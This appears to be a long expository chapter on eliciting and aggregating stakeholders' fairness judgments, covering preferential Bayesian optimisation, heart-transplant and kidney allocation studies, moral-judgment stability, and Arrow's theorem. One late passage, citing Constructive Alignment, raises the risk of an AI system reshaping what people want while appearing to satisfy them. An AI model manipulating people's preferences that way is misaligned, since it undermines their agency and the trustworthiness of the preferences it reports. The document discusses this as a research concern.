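Planners can therefore learn a criterion from a manageable number of answers only if they assume something about its form. If they use a weighted sum, they assume that lives and coverage trade off at the same rate at every level. If they use a Gaussian process, they assume a degree of smoothness. These assumptions partly specify fairness, because the planners choose the kind of formula and the residents' answers determine the numbers in it. Any conception of fairness that doesn't fit the formula is excluded before anyone answers a question.

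More answers can reveal some mistakes in the assumed form, but not all. They can show, for example, that a weighted sum keeps failing to predict what a resident says. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model and similar ones fit only people who judge each case independently of the others and whose reasons reduce to a single difference between scores. Someone who cares about how a rule treats people overall may not judge this way. Suppose a resident wants villages to get their fair share of fast responses, and planners ask which of two emergencies should get the only free ambulance. The right answer depends on who got the ambulance on other occasions, which the question doesn't mention.

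Comparisons of single cases can miss a concern for equal treatment entirely. Suppose a resident's only demand is that the service treat two identical emergencies alike, by sending an ambulance to both or to neither. A question about one emergency gives this resident no reason to prefer either answer. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can't detect the strongest concerns of this kind, even if the planners suspect that they exist. Questions about a whole year's results can detect them, but only if the planners have thought to include a metric for equal treatment.

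## Two attempts to optimise a learned ethical score

Planners can learn a resident's score first and search for the best policy afterwards, or they can alternate between the two. Alternating can require fewer questions, because planners don't need accurate scores for policies that are clearly bad.

### Searching and learning together

The alternating method is *preferential Bayesian optimisation*, which is meant for problems where nobody can calculate the quantity to be maximised and the only evidence about it comes from asking which of two options is better. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017) calls each question a duel and tries to find the best option with as few duels as possible. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for relying on comparisons, which is that people probably find it much harder to rate a performance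 numerically than to say which of two is better.

The method repeats a short loop:

1. Ask the person to compare a few pairs of options chosen at random.
2. Fit a model to the answers, usually a Gaussian process, which gives every option an estimated score and a margin of error.
3. Use the model to pick the next pair.
4. Ask about that pair, add the answer to the data and go back to step 2.

The rule for picking the next pair has to balance two aims, because an option can be worth trying for what it may teach or for how good it looks. Suppose the model has reached these estimates for three ambulance policies:

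| Policy | Estimated score | Margin of error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

A program that always picked the policy with the highest estimate would keep choosing B and learn very little. One that always picked the policy with the widest margin would choose F, which is probably poor. A common compromise is to add the margin to the estimate, which selects D. If the resident prefers D to B, the search has found a better policy. If not, D's estimate falls, its margin shrinks, and the program tries another policy.

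Trying an option can also be slow, laborious or dangerous. Erarslan and colleagues give the example of searching for the best avocado toast recipe, where somebody has to make and eat every slice. An ambulance policy might take a year to try, and a bad one could kill people. Planners therefore need a simulator, so that they can test policies without subjecting anyone to the bad ones.

Optimisation is also harder when there are many adjustable quantities. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing methods search the whole space of options, which grows very quickly as quantities are added. The paper introduces versions that look for improvements near a promising option instead. In tests on artificial problems and simulated control tasks, these local versions worked best when there were many quantities and the good options occupied a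 small region. Searching the whole space remained competitive on smoother problems with fewer quantities.

Most of these programs assume that a single score explains all the answers. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues, 2026) allows several types of preference, each with its own weights. The types can belong to different people, or to one person who puts cost first on some occasions and safety on others. The program estimates each type's weights and how common the type is. It asks some questions because the types would answer them differently, and others to refine the weights within a type.

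One test used 10,000 simulated designs for a plastics plant and three types of stakeholder, who prioritised economics, the environment and health and supplied about 40%, 35% and 25% of the answers respectively. Across the tests, the new method generally ended closer to the best possible design than methods that assume a single score. In one comparison, its shortfall was 0.282, compared with 0.697 for a single-score method. A single-score method did better when there was only one type of stakeholder.

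The program slightly underestimated how common the smallest group was. Because it searches for the design with the highest average score across types, weighted by how common each type is, underestimating a group also reduces that group's influence on the design. All the preferences in these tests were simulated, and Dubey and colleagues name trials with real decision makers as a next step.

### Searching for revealing tests

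Parashar and colleagues applied preferential Bayesian optimisation to ethics in SEED-SET, the method behind the generator study. SEED-SET tests a system without tuning it. The system's rules stay fixed while SEED-SET searches for *scenarios*, the situations in which to test it. In MIT News, the senior author, Chuchu Fan, describes the aim as a systematic way to "discover the unknown unknowns" before anything bad happens. For example, a drone's designers may want to know which arrangements of buildings lead it to do the most damage.

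The distinction is less clear in the electricity case. There, a scenario is itself a plan for placing generators, so the highest-scoring scenario is also the plan the judge rates highest. Even so, the program only changes the inputs to a fixed simulation of the network.

SEED-SET uses two Gaussian processes. One predicts the metrics from the scenario, and the other predicts the judge's score from the metrics, so on the larger network the second model works with four metrics instead of 40 quantities. Both models use an approximation that summarises the data with a small number of points. For 1,000 observations, an exact Gaussian process takes on the order of a billion steps, while the approximation takes about 2.5 million with 50 summary points.

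The rule for choosing scenarios adds three quantities:

value of a scenario = information about the metrics + expected information about the judge's score + expected score

Information here means how much a result should reduce the model's uncertainty. A street plan unlike any the program has tried offers information about the metrics, because nobody knows how much damage the drone would do there. A scenario offers information about the judge's score if its predicted metrics differ from those the judge has already compared. The expected score is higher for scenarios that resemble those the judge has preferred. The rule picks two scenarios together so that the judge can compare them.

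The rule adds these quantities without weighting them, although scores and information are measured in different units. If the scores span a wider range, the expected score counts for more and the program explores less.

For the electricity networks, the judge was GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and the search began with 10 random comparisons. The written criterion put service to neglected areas first and cost second, with an instruction to ignore the other two metrics, robustness to faults and evenness of voltage. The metric called "Fairness" in the study therefore had no effect on the judgments in the main electricity test.

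To measure success, Parashar and colleagues scored each plan by its service to neglected areas minus half its cost. SEED-SET found higher-scoring plans than any other method on both networks. A single Gaussian process that predicted the judgment directly from the plan beat random search on the small network but not on the large one. Two other methods didn't beat random search on either network. These two came from research on predicting people's answers, and a method that predicts answers well isn't necessarily good at finding the best option.

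**The fire-rescue drone.** In the second case, a simulated drone flies over a district where buildings are on fire. It must decide whether to spray each building with a toxic fire retardant or keep looking. Thirty numbers describe a scenario, but only nine, such as the density of trees and the position of a petrol station, affect the result. The other 21 make the search harder. The metrics are the damage from the chemical, the damage from untreated fire, and the risk that the fire will spread between buildings.

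GPT-4o was instructed to prefer scenarios with *more* chemical damage and a higher risk of spread, because these are harder tests for the drone. A high score means that a scenario is revealing, not that it is desirable. Anyone using the score to choose the drone's behaviour would have to reverse it first.

SEED-SET again found higher-scoring scenarios than its rivals. In tests with parts of the rule removed, using only the expected score worked better than using only the two kinds of information. The full rule did best, and it also covered more of the range of possible scenarios. Overall, Parashar and colleagues report up to twice as many optimal test scenarios as other methods, and 1.25 times the coverage.

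### A stakeholder with written instructions

These results show that the search is efficient. They give much less evidence that the method can capture a criterion nobody can specify, because the criterion in each test was already written down. A programmer could write the electricity criterion in a few lines of code. GPT-4o applied this criterion, the program learned from GPT-4o's answers, and a formula based on the same criterion measured the result.

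A test of this kind is a good place to begin because researchers can measure how close a search comes to the best option only if they know what that option is, and with a real stakeholder they don't. But the formula must sometimes disagree with the criterion, which can rank plan A above B, B above C, and C above A. Parashar and colleagues checked the formula by having GPT-4o compare many pairs of plans, then rating the plans from the results as if they were players in a tournament. The ratings and the formula showed roughly the same trends.

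They also varied the judge in the fire case by changing the wording of the instructions, the randomness of the answers and the language model. The average result stayed between 5.2 and 5.4 on their scale, well within the normal variation between runs, so the search doesn't depend on one exact prompt. But all the judges used much the same criterion, so the similar results don't show that a resident or a firefighter would accept it.

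In another test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to find a fair compromise between a policymaker, a utility operator, a community advocate and a market operator. At first, both operators cared about cost. When the researchers removed cost from the utility operator's concerns, the search moved to plans that were more expensive and served neglected areas better. The method therefore responded to what the stakeholders wanted, but GPT-4o had no instructions for weighing one stakeholder against another, so it chose what counted as a fair compromise.

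Only one test used data from real people, on travel between Sydney and Melbourne. GPT-4o received examples of 12 travellers and then chose which of two invented travellers was more likely to fly. The travellers it chose had an average party size of 1.53, against 1.57 for real air travellers, and roughly similar travel times. Their waiting time was 87 minutes, against 47 for real air travellers, a difference Parashar and colleagues attribute to their simulator. Predicting who will fly is also a different task from judging what is fair.

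The heart-transplant study used a stronger test. It had people judge by their own standards, then checked whether the learned score predicted answers that the program hadn't been given.

### Learning weights for heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues first learned how people trade off six outcomes of the whole transplant system, then used the learned weights to design an allocation policy.

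Twenty-six people finished the questions, and another 22 gave up partway. All 26 came from academic communities, 14 had doctorates, and 16 were 35 or younger. The study doesn't report whether any of them had needed a transplant or worked in transplantation. Zilberstein and colleagues compare the size of the group to the number of large transplant centres in the United States, but this doesn't make the group representative of doctors or patients.

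For each person, the program learned a weighted sum of the six metrics, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers then averaged the weights across people, which is one of several ways to combine them.

| Metric | Range | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 5–22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 50–100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
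| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients from poor areas | 20–80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match | 20–80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Distance each heart travels | 0–1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Dividing each weight by its range shows the trade-offs. One more year of life per heart adds 0.37/17, or about 0.022, to the average score, and one more percentage point of survival on the waiting list adds 0.28/50, or 0.0056. The average participant would therefore give up a year of life per heart for about four points of survival, or for about 15 points on the transplant rate for patients from poor areas.

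The standard deviation shows how much individuals' weights differed from the mean. For patients who are hard to match, it is larger than the mean weight of 0.10. Since no weight can be negative, most people must have given this metric little weight while a few gave it a great deal, so the mean describes neither group well.

### How well the weights predicted answers

The 10 random questions at the end of each session produced 260 answers, and each person's own weights correctly predicted 75.8% of them on average. Some misses were unavoidable, because 12 answers were "too close to call" and the weights almost never produce an exact tie. Without those answers, accuracy was 80%. Accuracy varied between people, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

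Nearly two thirds of the errors were on close questions, where the two options' scores were within 0.1 of each other. If we count those answers as correct, accuracy rises to 91.2%. But a gap of 0.1 isn't small, since it is equivalent to more than four years of life per donor heart at the average weights.

It is also unclear how much of the accuracy came from learning each person's values. In some of the random questions, one option is much better on the metrics that nearly everyone cares about. The study didn't test how many answers equal weights or the group's average weights would have predicted. If either had predicted 70%, say, asking each person 40 questions would have added little.

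The researchers compared the weights with three language models, which don't have to represent a person's values as a weighted sum. Thirteen participants had explained at least one of their choices in writing. The researchers gave the models these participants' earlier answers and explanations, then used the models to predict each participant's last 10 answers.

| Method | Accuracy across the three models |
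|---|---|
| Language model alone | 65–73% |
| Language model that also sees the learned weights | 72–79% |
| Weights for clear cases, language model for close ones | 75–78% |
| Learned weights alone | 82% |

The learned weights did best, but they predicted only about four more of the 130 answers correctly than the best language model. Two of the three language models were small, and a stronger one might close that gap. The comparison also didn't test other formulas, such as a nonlinear score, which might have predicted the answers better than the learned weights or the language models.

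This is still better evidence than SEED-SET's tests provide, because the participants had no written criterion to follow and a simple formula predicted most of their later answers. But the evidence covers only their answers to tables of six numbers.

### Testing the new transplant policy

Zilberstein and colleagues then looked for a policy that would maximise the averaged score. They used a simulator built on historical records of American donors and patients. For January to March 2019, a program with data on the whole period calculated which patient should have received each heart. A neural network learned to imitate these choices using only what is known when a heart becomes available. The resulting policy ranks patients by the years of life each would probably gain, plus a learned correction for the other metrics.

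The researchers tested it on data from April to December 2019 against three alternatives. The first is the current American policy, which sorts patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood type and distance, and then by waiting time. The second is a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life. The third is the hindsight optimum, the best a planner could do knowing every donor and patient in advance.

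| Metric | Current policy | Life years only | New policy | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poor areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
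| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Averaged score | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Score as a share of the optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The current policy reaches 0.66 of the optimum and the new one 0.95. But the rule that counts only life years reaches 0.92 without using anybody's answers. About nine tenths of the new policy's gain over the current one comes from life years, so maximising them alone would have achieved most of the improvement.

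Comparing the new policy with the life-years rule shows more clearly what the elicited weights added. The new policy gains 0.11 fewer years of life per heart, but its transplant rate is 5.4 percentage points higher for patients from poor areas and 3.3 points higher for those who are hard to match. The life-years rule leaves hard-to-match patients worse off than they are now, and the new policy avoids this. These differences matter for the patients concerned, but they add only 0.011 to the averaged score, far less than the gaps at which the weights often mispredicted people's choices.

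The ratios also depend on an arbitrary choice of zero, like a ratio of two temperatures in Celsius. The scale for survival on the waiting list starts at 50%. If it started at 0% and each percentage point counted as much as before, every policy's score would rise by 0.28. The current policy would then reach 0.79 of the optimum and the new one 0.97, although no patient's treatment would change. The new policy closes 84% of the gap between the current policy and the optimum, and the life-years rule closes 77%. These shares don't depend on the choice of zero.

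Distance is the one metric that got worse. Hearts travel 731 miles on average under the new policy, 20% further than now. A donor heart lasts less than about four hours outside the body, so longer journeys raise the risk of wasting it or of the transplant failing. The extra 121 miles lower the score by only 0.005, because participants gave distance so little weight. Surgeons and transport teams might have given it more. Distance also accounts for about two thirds of the remaining gap between the new policy and the optimum, under which hearts travel less than half as far for almost the same gain in years of life.

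Some of the questions described systems very unlike the simulated ones. In one example, the two options had waiting-list survival of 53.5% and 67.4%, but every policy in the simulation kept it between 87% and 88%. Waiting-list survival had the second-largest weight, but it varied so little that it had almost no effect on which policy won. The current system's 4.53 years of life per heart is also below the lowest value on the researchers' scale. Answers about systems so unlike the simulated ones apply to the real choice only if people trade the metrics off at the same rate whatever their values, as a weighted sum assumes.

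The years of life are estimates too. Statistical models predict how long each patient would live with and without a given heart, and the new policy uses such predictions to choose patients. If a model overestimates one patient's gain, that patient is more likely to get the heart, and the policy's estimated benefit may include years that the patient never lives.

Zilberstein and colleagues designed the new policy to maximise the averaged score and then graded it by that score, so the result of 0.95 shows that the search came close to its target, but not whether people would choose the policy. The researchers could have tested that by showing participants the simulated results without labels. Most would probably prefer the new policy to the current one, since it is better on five of the six metrics. On the study's scales, anyone who gives years of life at least 0.37 times as much weight as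 distance would prefer it. It is less certain whether people would prefer the new policy to the life-years rule, because that depends on how much they care about patients from poor areas and patients who are hard to match. The 26 participants disagreed widely about how much weight to give hard-to-match patients.

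## How stable and well-modelled moral answers are

Zilberstein and colleagues didn't ask the heart study's participants the same questions again later, so nobody knows whether their answers would have changed after a week. If so, it is unclear what the learned weights describe.

*How Stable are Moral Judgments* (2022) points out that people generally expect moral views to be steadier than tastes. For example, changing your mind every week about who should get a kidney needs a justification that ordering a different dish every week does not.

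### Asking the same question again

In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how stable people's moral views are. They showed participants pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. Eight attributes described each patient, including years on the waiting list, years of life gained, number of children and past violent crimes. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

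Each session had 60 comparisons, and sessions were about two days apart. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and attributes in a new order each time so that people were less likely to recognise the repeats. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time. They were most consistent on the two easiest pairs, where one patient was ahead on seven of the eight attributes. Their answers varied more when the advantages were evenly split, and people who considered many attributes varied more than those who relied on a few.

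These figures slightly understate the variation, because a person's "usual" answer is whichever one they gave more often. Someone who answered the same question ten times by tossing a coin would, on average, seem to give their usual answer 62% of the time.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a weak rank correlation of −0.12), but some people changed much more than others. The researchers split people at the median on two measures: how steady their answers were and how well their models agreed. On both measures, 147 people were in the steadier half and 153 in the other.

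Neural networks that were each trained on one person's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the less steady group than for the steadier one. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the networks in every group. For the less steady people, the networks' errors also tended to increase as people answered more questions after the training.

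Part of this gap comes from how the researchers formed the groups. If a person's rule is hard to fit, the models from different sessions will disagree and predict badly even if the person never changes. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, an earlier and smaller study by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), shows how large this effect can be. It used an artificial judge programmed to always apply the same rule, beginning with who had waited longer. Models fitted to the judge's answers from different sessions agreed on only about 89% of all possible pairs. Models fitted to one real person's sessions agreed on about 80%, and models of different people on about 73%.

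About half of the disagreement between a person's own models could therefore come from fitting each model to only 60 answers. The true share may be larger, because real people's rules are probably harder to fit than the judge's.

The answers themselves are more direct evidence of stability. In the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' two experiments, 52 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on three easy pairs and 86–88% of the time on three hard ones. Only five people never changed their answer to any repeated pair. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes.

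### The limit on prediction

This variation limits how well any model can predict a person's answers. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a question with probability p, independently on each occasion, where p is more than one half. A model that always predicts the usual answer is right with probability p. No model can do better, because predicting the other answer is right only with probability 1 − p.

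Two sittings agree if the person gives the usual answer both times or the unusual answer both times, so

P(two sittings agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.86, the average for the hard kidney pairs, this is 0.74 + 0.02, or 0.76. A model that has learned the person's usual answer can therefore predict their next answer 86% of the time, while their previous answer matches it only 76% of the time. For a group whose average is 0.86, two sittings agree somewhat more often than 76% of the time, because some people almost always give the same answer.

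The formula also helps to compare studies that measure stability differently. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments*, people twice rated the same six dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, with 6–8 days between sittings. On average, 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other. This figure counts changes between two sittings, whereas the 14% for the hard kidney pairs counts unusual answers. Under the formula, 14% changing sides corresponds to a p of a little over 0.9, so these judgments were steadier than the hard kidney choices.

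The limit differs between questions. If four fifths of a survey's questions are easy, with p at 0.99, and the rest are hard, with p at 0.86, a perfect model would predict about 96% of the answers. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) trained models that predicted 89–92% of people's choices about who should get a kidney. Most of these choices were between patients with randomly chosen attributes, and in many such pairs one patient clearly has the stronger claim. A single model of the whole group did about as well as separate models of each person, so high accuracy on random pairs doesn't show that a model has captured what is distinctive about anyone's values.

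In the heart study, each person's weights predicted 80% of their answers, excluding answers of "too close to call". If participants would have repeated their usual answers 86% of the time, a better formula could have gained at most 6 percentage points. If they would have done so 98% of the time, it could have gained up to 18. Repeating a few questions on another day would have shown which rate was closer.

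Repeating each question also gives more reliable answers. With p at 0.86, the majority of three independent answers matches the usual answer about 95% of the time, and the majority of five about 98% of the time. But this would turn a survey of 40 questions into one of 120 or 200. Planners can't save effort by skipping the hard questions either, because the near-ties that people answer least consistently are also the most informative about the weights.

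Planners can still learn a score despite the limit on prediction. If a person's underlying weights stay fixed and their answers vary only at random, more answers will bring the estimates closer to those weights. But if the weights change, combining answers from different months may produce average weights that the person never held.

### Thresholds and weights

Even a person whose answers never vary may not follow a weighted sum. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation between January and July 2024. Each discussed which attributes should matter, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained why.

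Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some counted whether a patient had any children but not how many. One of them explained that losing a parent is as terrible for one child as for two: "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others gave extra weight to a wait of five to ten years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live that long on average. Two people thought dependents mattered only if they or the patient were young, so the weight on one attribute depended on another.

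Six people were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. Four changed their minds while talking. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but after seeing an actual pair began to treat it as a sign of quality of life.

Many participants said that weighting each attribute and adding up the results best described what they did, but they could only say which attributes counted for more. Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models don't accurately capture how people make moral decisions. In the heart study, however, a weighted sum predicted answers better than language models given people's explanations.

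These findings are compatible, partly because a weighted sum can give the same answers as a rule that sounds quite different. Suppose someone decides by number of dependents, breaks ties by years of life gained, and breaks any remaining ties by years waited. If every attribute is a whole number from 0 to 9, weights of 100, 10 and 1 reproduce this rule exactly. A formula can therefore predict people's choices without following the steps they describe in interviews.

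Some moral rules cannot be expressed as a weighted sum, and planners can test for them. Suppose a person gives a kidney to a patient with one child and 10 years to gain, rather than to one with no children and 15 years to gain. If a weighted sum explains this choice, the person must also prefer a patient with two children and 10 years to gain over one with one child and 15 years to gain. Someone who cares whether a patient has children, but not how many, will instead choose the patient with one child and 15 years to gain.

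The questions in the two studies also differed. The system-wide figures in the heart study already combine thousands of patients, so a rule like "any children or none" doesn't obviously apply to them. People may still have thresholds for system-wide results, such as a minimum survival rate, but may use them less often.

The heart study's comparison was also narrow, because it tested no threshold rules and covered only people who had chosen to write explanations. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that these people may have been more engaged and consistent than the others. The models in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) use rules like those people described in the interviews, and they predicted kidney choices with high accuracy. Planners should therefore test such rules before settling on a weighted sum for choices between individual patients.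 A weighted sum is a reasonable starting point for system-wide results, but nobody has yet shown that it is the best formula.

### Preferences made during questioning

Statistical models of people's answers usually assume that a preference exists before anyone asks about it. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering, especially when the options are complex and unfamiliar. How a question is asked can then help determine the preference.

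The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who ran one of their experiments on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. A typical pair of bets was:

- Safe bet: an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- Long shot: a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Both bets win 9 chips on average. People first chose one of them, then stated the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this switch between choosing and pricing a *preference reversal*. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the poor odds. People choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds.

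Something similar happens when lives are at stake. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make them equally good. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found reversals in moral judgments too. Across six studies with 719 people, the way the researchers asked could change which of two actions people judged more moral.

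Asking residents to choose between ambulance policies A and B may therefore yield a higher weight on lives than asking how much extra coverage would make up for losing ten lives. Repeating either question would not reveal this problem, because a resident could answer each one the same way every time and still have two conflicting rankings.

Some preferences seem to exist before anyone asks about them, rather than being constructed in answering. People gave almost perfectly steady answers to the easy kidney pairs, for example. Economists also eliminated preference reversals between bets in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But a moral survey has no such feedback, and making people consistent doesn't show which of their earlier answers was their real preference.

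If people construct their preferences while answering, planners need a good way to help them do it. Slovic quotes a proposal that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". They would help people to break a decision into parts, consider each one and explain how the parts fit together. For the ambulance policies, they could ask residents in both ways how much weight to give to lives, show them any conflict between their answers and let them resolve it. Residents could defend the resulting view, but the designers would have helped to shape it.

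### Noise or learning

Suppose a resident's answers imply a weight of 0.7 on lives in January and 0.3 in March. The choice between policies A, B and C then depends on why the answers changed. If the difference is random variation around a settled view, the best estimate is about 0.5, which selects B. If the resident learned something between the two dates, the March weight is the right one, which selects C. If the resident was tired in March and looked only at coverage, the January weight is better, which selects A.

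Some changes in people's moral answers are clearly noise. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of research, notes that some influences are morally irrelevant according to a very wide range of moral theories. One example is which patient appears on the left of the screen. Planners can look for such influences by changing only the position or the wording. They should show both versions to the same people, because comparisons between different people can't accurately measure how much wording affects moral judgments, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects*.

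The order of the answers also helps explain why they vary. Someone who chooses patient A five times and then patient B five times has the same stability score as someone who alternates between them. The first person may have changed their mind, while the second is probably undecided or guessing. Someone who regards the patients as equal can also give different answers without changing their view.

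But a lasting change is not necessarily learning. In the study of 404 people, those with steady answers relied more on their most important attribute as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of reading eight attributes. Keswani and colleagues point out that planners should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but that they can't tell the two cases apart from people's choices alone.

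Reasons are better evidence of learning. The person who came to see the ability to work as a sign of quality of life could explain the change, and other people could assess the explanation. Learning of this kind may be uncommon when people only answer the same questions again. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that reasons could not easily explain changes in people's moral judgments. But in the interviews, where researchers asked people to explain themselves, four out of 20 changed their minds during a single conversation. If a survey never asks for reasons, people have less opportunity to learn, and planners are less able to recognise when they have learned.

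Giving more weight to recent answers makes sense when people are learning as they answer, but it would give too much influence to a tired person's last session. Inconsistent answers can be treated as errors when the variation is random, though this may remove a sincere change of mind. Neither the latest answer nor the average therefore takes priority automatically.

When the cause is unclear, it is probably fairest to show the person both answers and ask which one they stand by and why. If they can't decide, planners should record that instead of choosing for them. Some philosophers would count only the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and had thought carefully, but planners can't observe those directly.

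Asking people to reconsider their answers also gives the questioner influence over them. A planner could accept changes towards the policy they favour and dismiss the rest as noise, or keep asking until the resident agrees. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises this problem for AI systems. If the only goal is to satisfy the preferences people express, a system that changes what people want looks as successful as one that respects their agency. Planners can reduce this risk by deciding which changes to count before seeing the answers, and applying the same test to changes in either direction.

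The kidney studies lasted about two weeks, but a health service may keep an ambulance policy for ten years. The service would have to ask residents again during that time, and decide beforehand how large a change in their answers would justify changing the policy.

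## What theory allows when stakeholders disagree

Suppose planners have learned every resident's ranking perfectly and the rankings will never change. The health service still has to adopt one policy, and a majority vote on each pair may not produce one. Take three residents with these rankings, best first:

- Resident 1: A, B, C
- Resident 2: B, C, A
- Resident 3: C, A, B

Two of the three stakeholders prefer policy A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each policy loses a majority vote to one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the service holds a vote between two policies and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the policy.

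In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow saw this pattern in the US Congress, whose members were choosing between no federal aid for schools, aid for public schools only, and aid for both public and church schools.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any other rule could turn people's rankings into a group ranking without such trouble. The rankings can reflect whatever standards people think relevant, including their views about fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern list of what he required:

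- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Ordering*: the result is always complete and transitive, perhaps with ties.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the result ranks it higher.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the order of any two options in the result depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

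Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options.

Arrow's proof for two people shows where the conflict arises. Suppose a rule puts A above B whenever a town resident prefers A and a farmer prefers B. Let the resident rank the policies A, B, C and the farmer B, C, A. The rule puts A above B by assumption, and B above C because both people do, so it must put A above C. Only the resident prefers A to C. By independence, their opinions of B can't affect this result, so the rule must put A above C whenever the resident prefers A and the farmer prefers C. Arrow repeats the step for the other pairs until the resident wins every disagreement, which makes the resident a dictator.

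To avoid a dictator, the rule would have to treat every disagreement as a tie, which leads to a contradiction. For example, the resident might rank the options A, B, C and the farmer C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, so the rule puts A above B. They disagree about B and C, so those two tie, which puts A above C. But they also disagree about A and C, so those two should tie. The result also holds for any larger number of people.

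The theorem shows that no method is guaranteed to meet all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting meets them all when there are only two, and with more it still produces a ranking for many combinations of preferences. Planners can also meet any four of the conditions by giving up the fifth. *Salvaging Majority Rule* (Starr and Kravitz, 2009) gives examples for four of the conditions. A group that gives up non-dictatorship can appoint a king, and one that gives up unanimity can write a fixed ranking into its constitution. Giving up independence lets the group award points for each place in people's rankings, and giving up unrestricted domain lets it sometimes use majority voting. Relaxing the ordering condition is of limited help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if only ties may be intransitive, any rule that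 meets the other conditions gives every member of some group a veto.

Independence is the most disputed condition. Arrow defended it with the example of a candidate who dies after an election, whose place on the ballots should not affect the choice among the survivors. But the condition also excludes information that a fair decision may need. The economist Marc Fleurbaey imagines that Ann has ten apples and two oranges, while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. One test of fairness is whether either would rather have the other's fruit, which depends on how Ann and Bob rank a swap. If the proposal is to move one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann, independence allows the decision to depend only on Ann being for it and Bob being against it. The decision therefore can't depend on whether the transfer would remove envy or create it.

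### Rules that reward dishonesty

A health service needs to choose one policy but doesn't need a complete group ranking. Bonanno's *Misrepresentation of Preferences* suggests that Arrow may have asked for too much by requiring such a ranking. Choosing only a winner raises a different problem, because people may get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

For example, suppose the town resident gives lives a weight of 0.7 and the farmer gives them 0.3. The average is 0.5, which selects B. If the resident claims a weight of 0.9, the average becomes 0.6 and selects A, which the resident prefers. The farmer can restore B by claiming 0.1, but then the planners have a false record of what each person values.

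Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1974), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, independently proved a limit on rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. Under any such rule, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, the same person always gets their first choice, or no more than two options can ever win. Gibbard's proof also covers methods that ask for something other than rankings, so planners can't avoid this result by redesigning the questionnaire.

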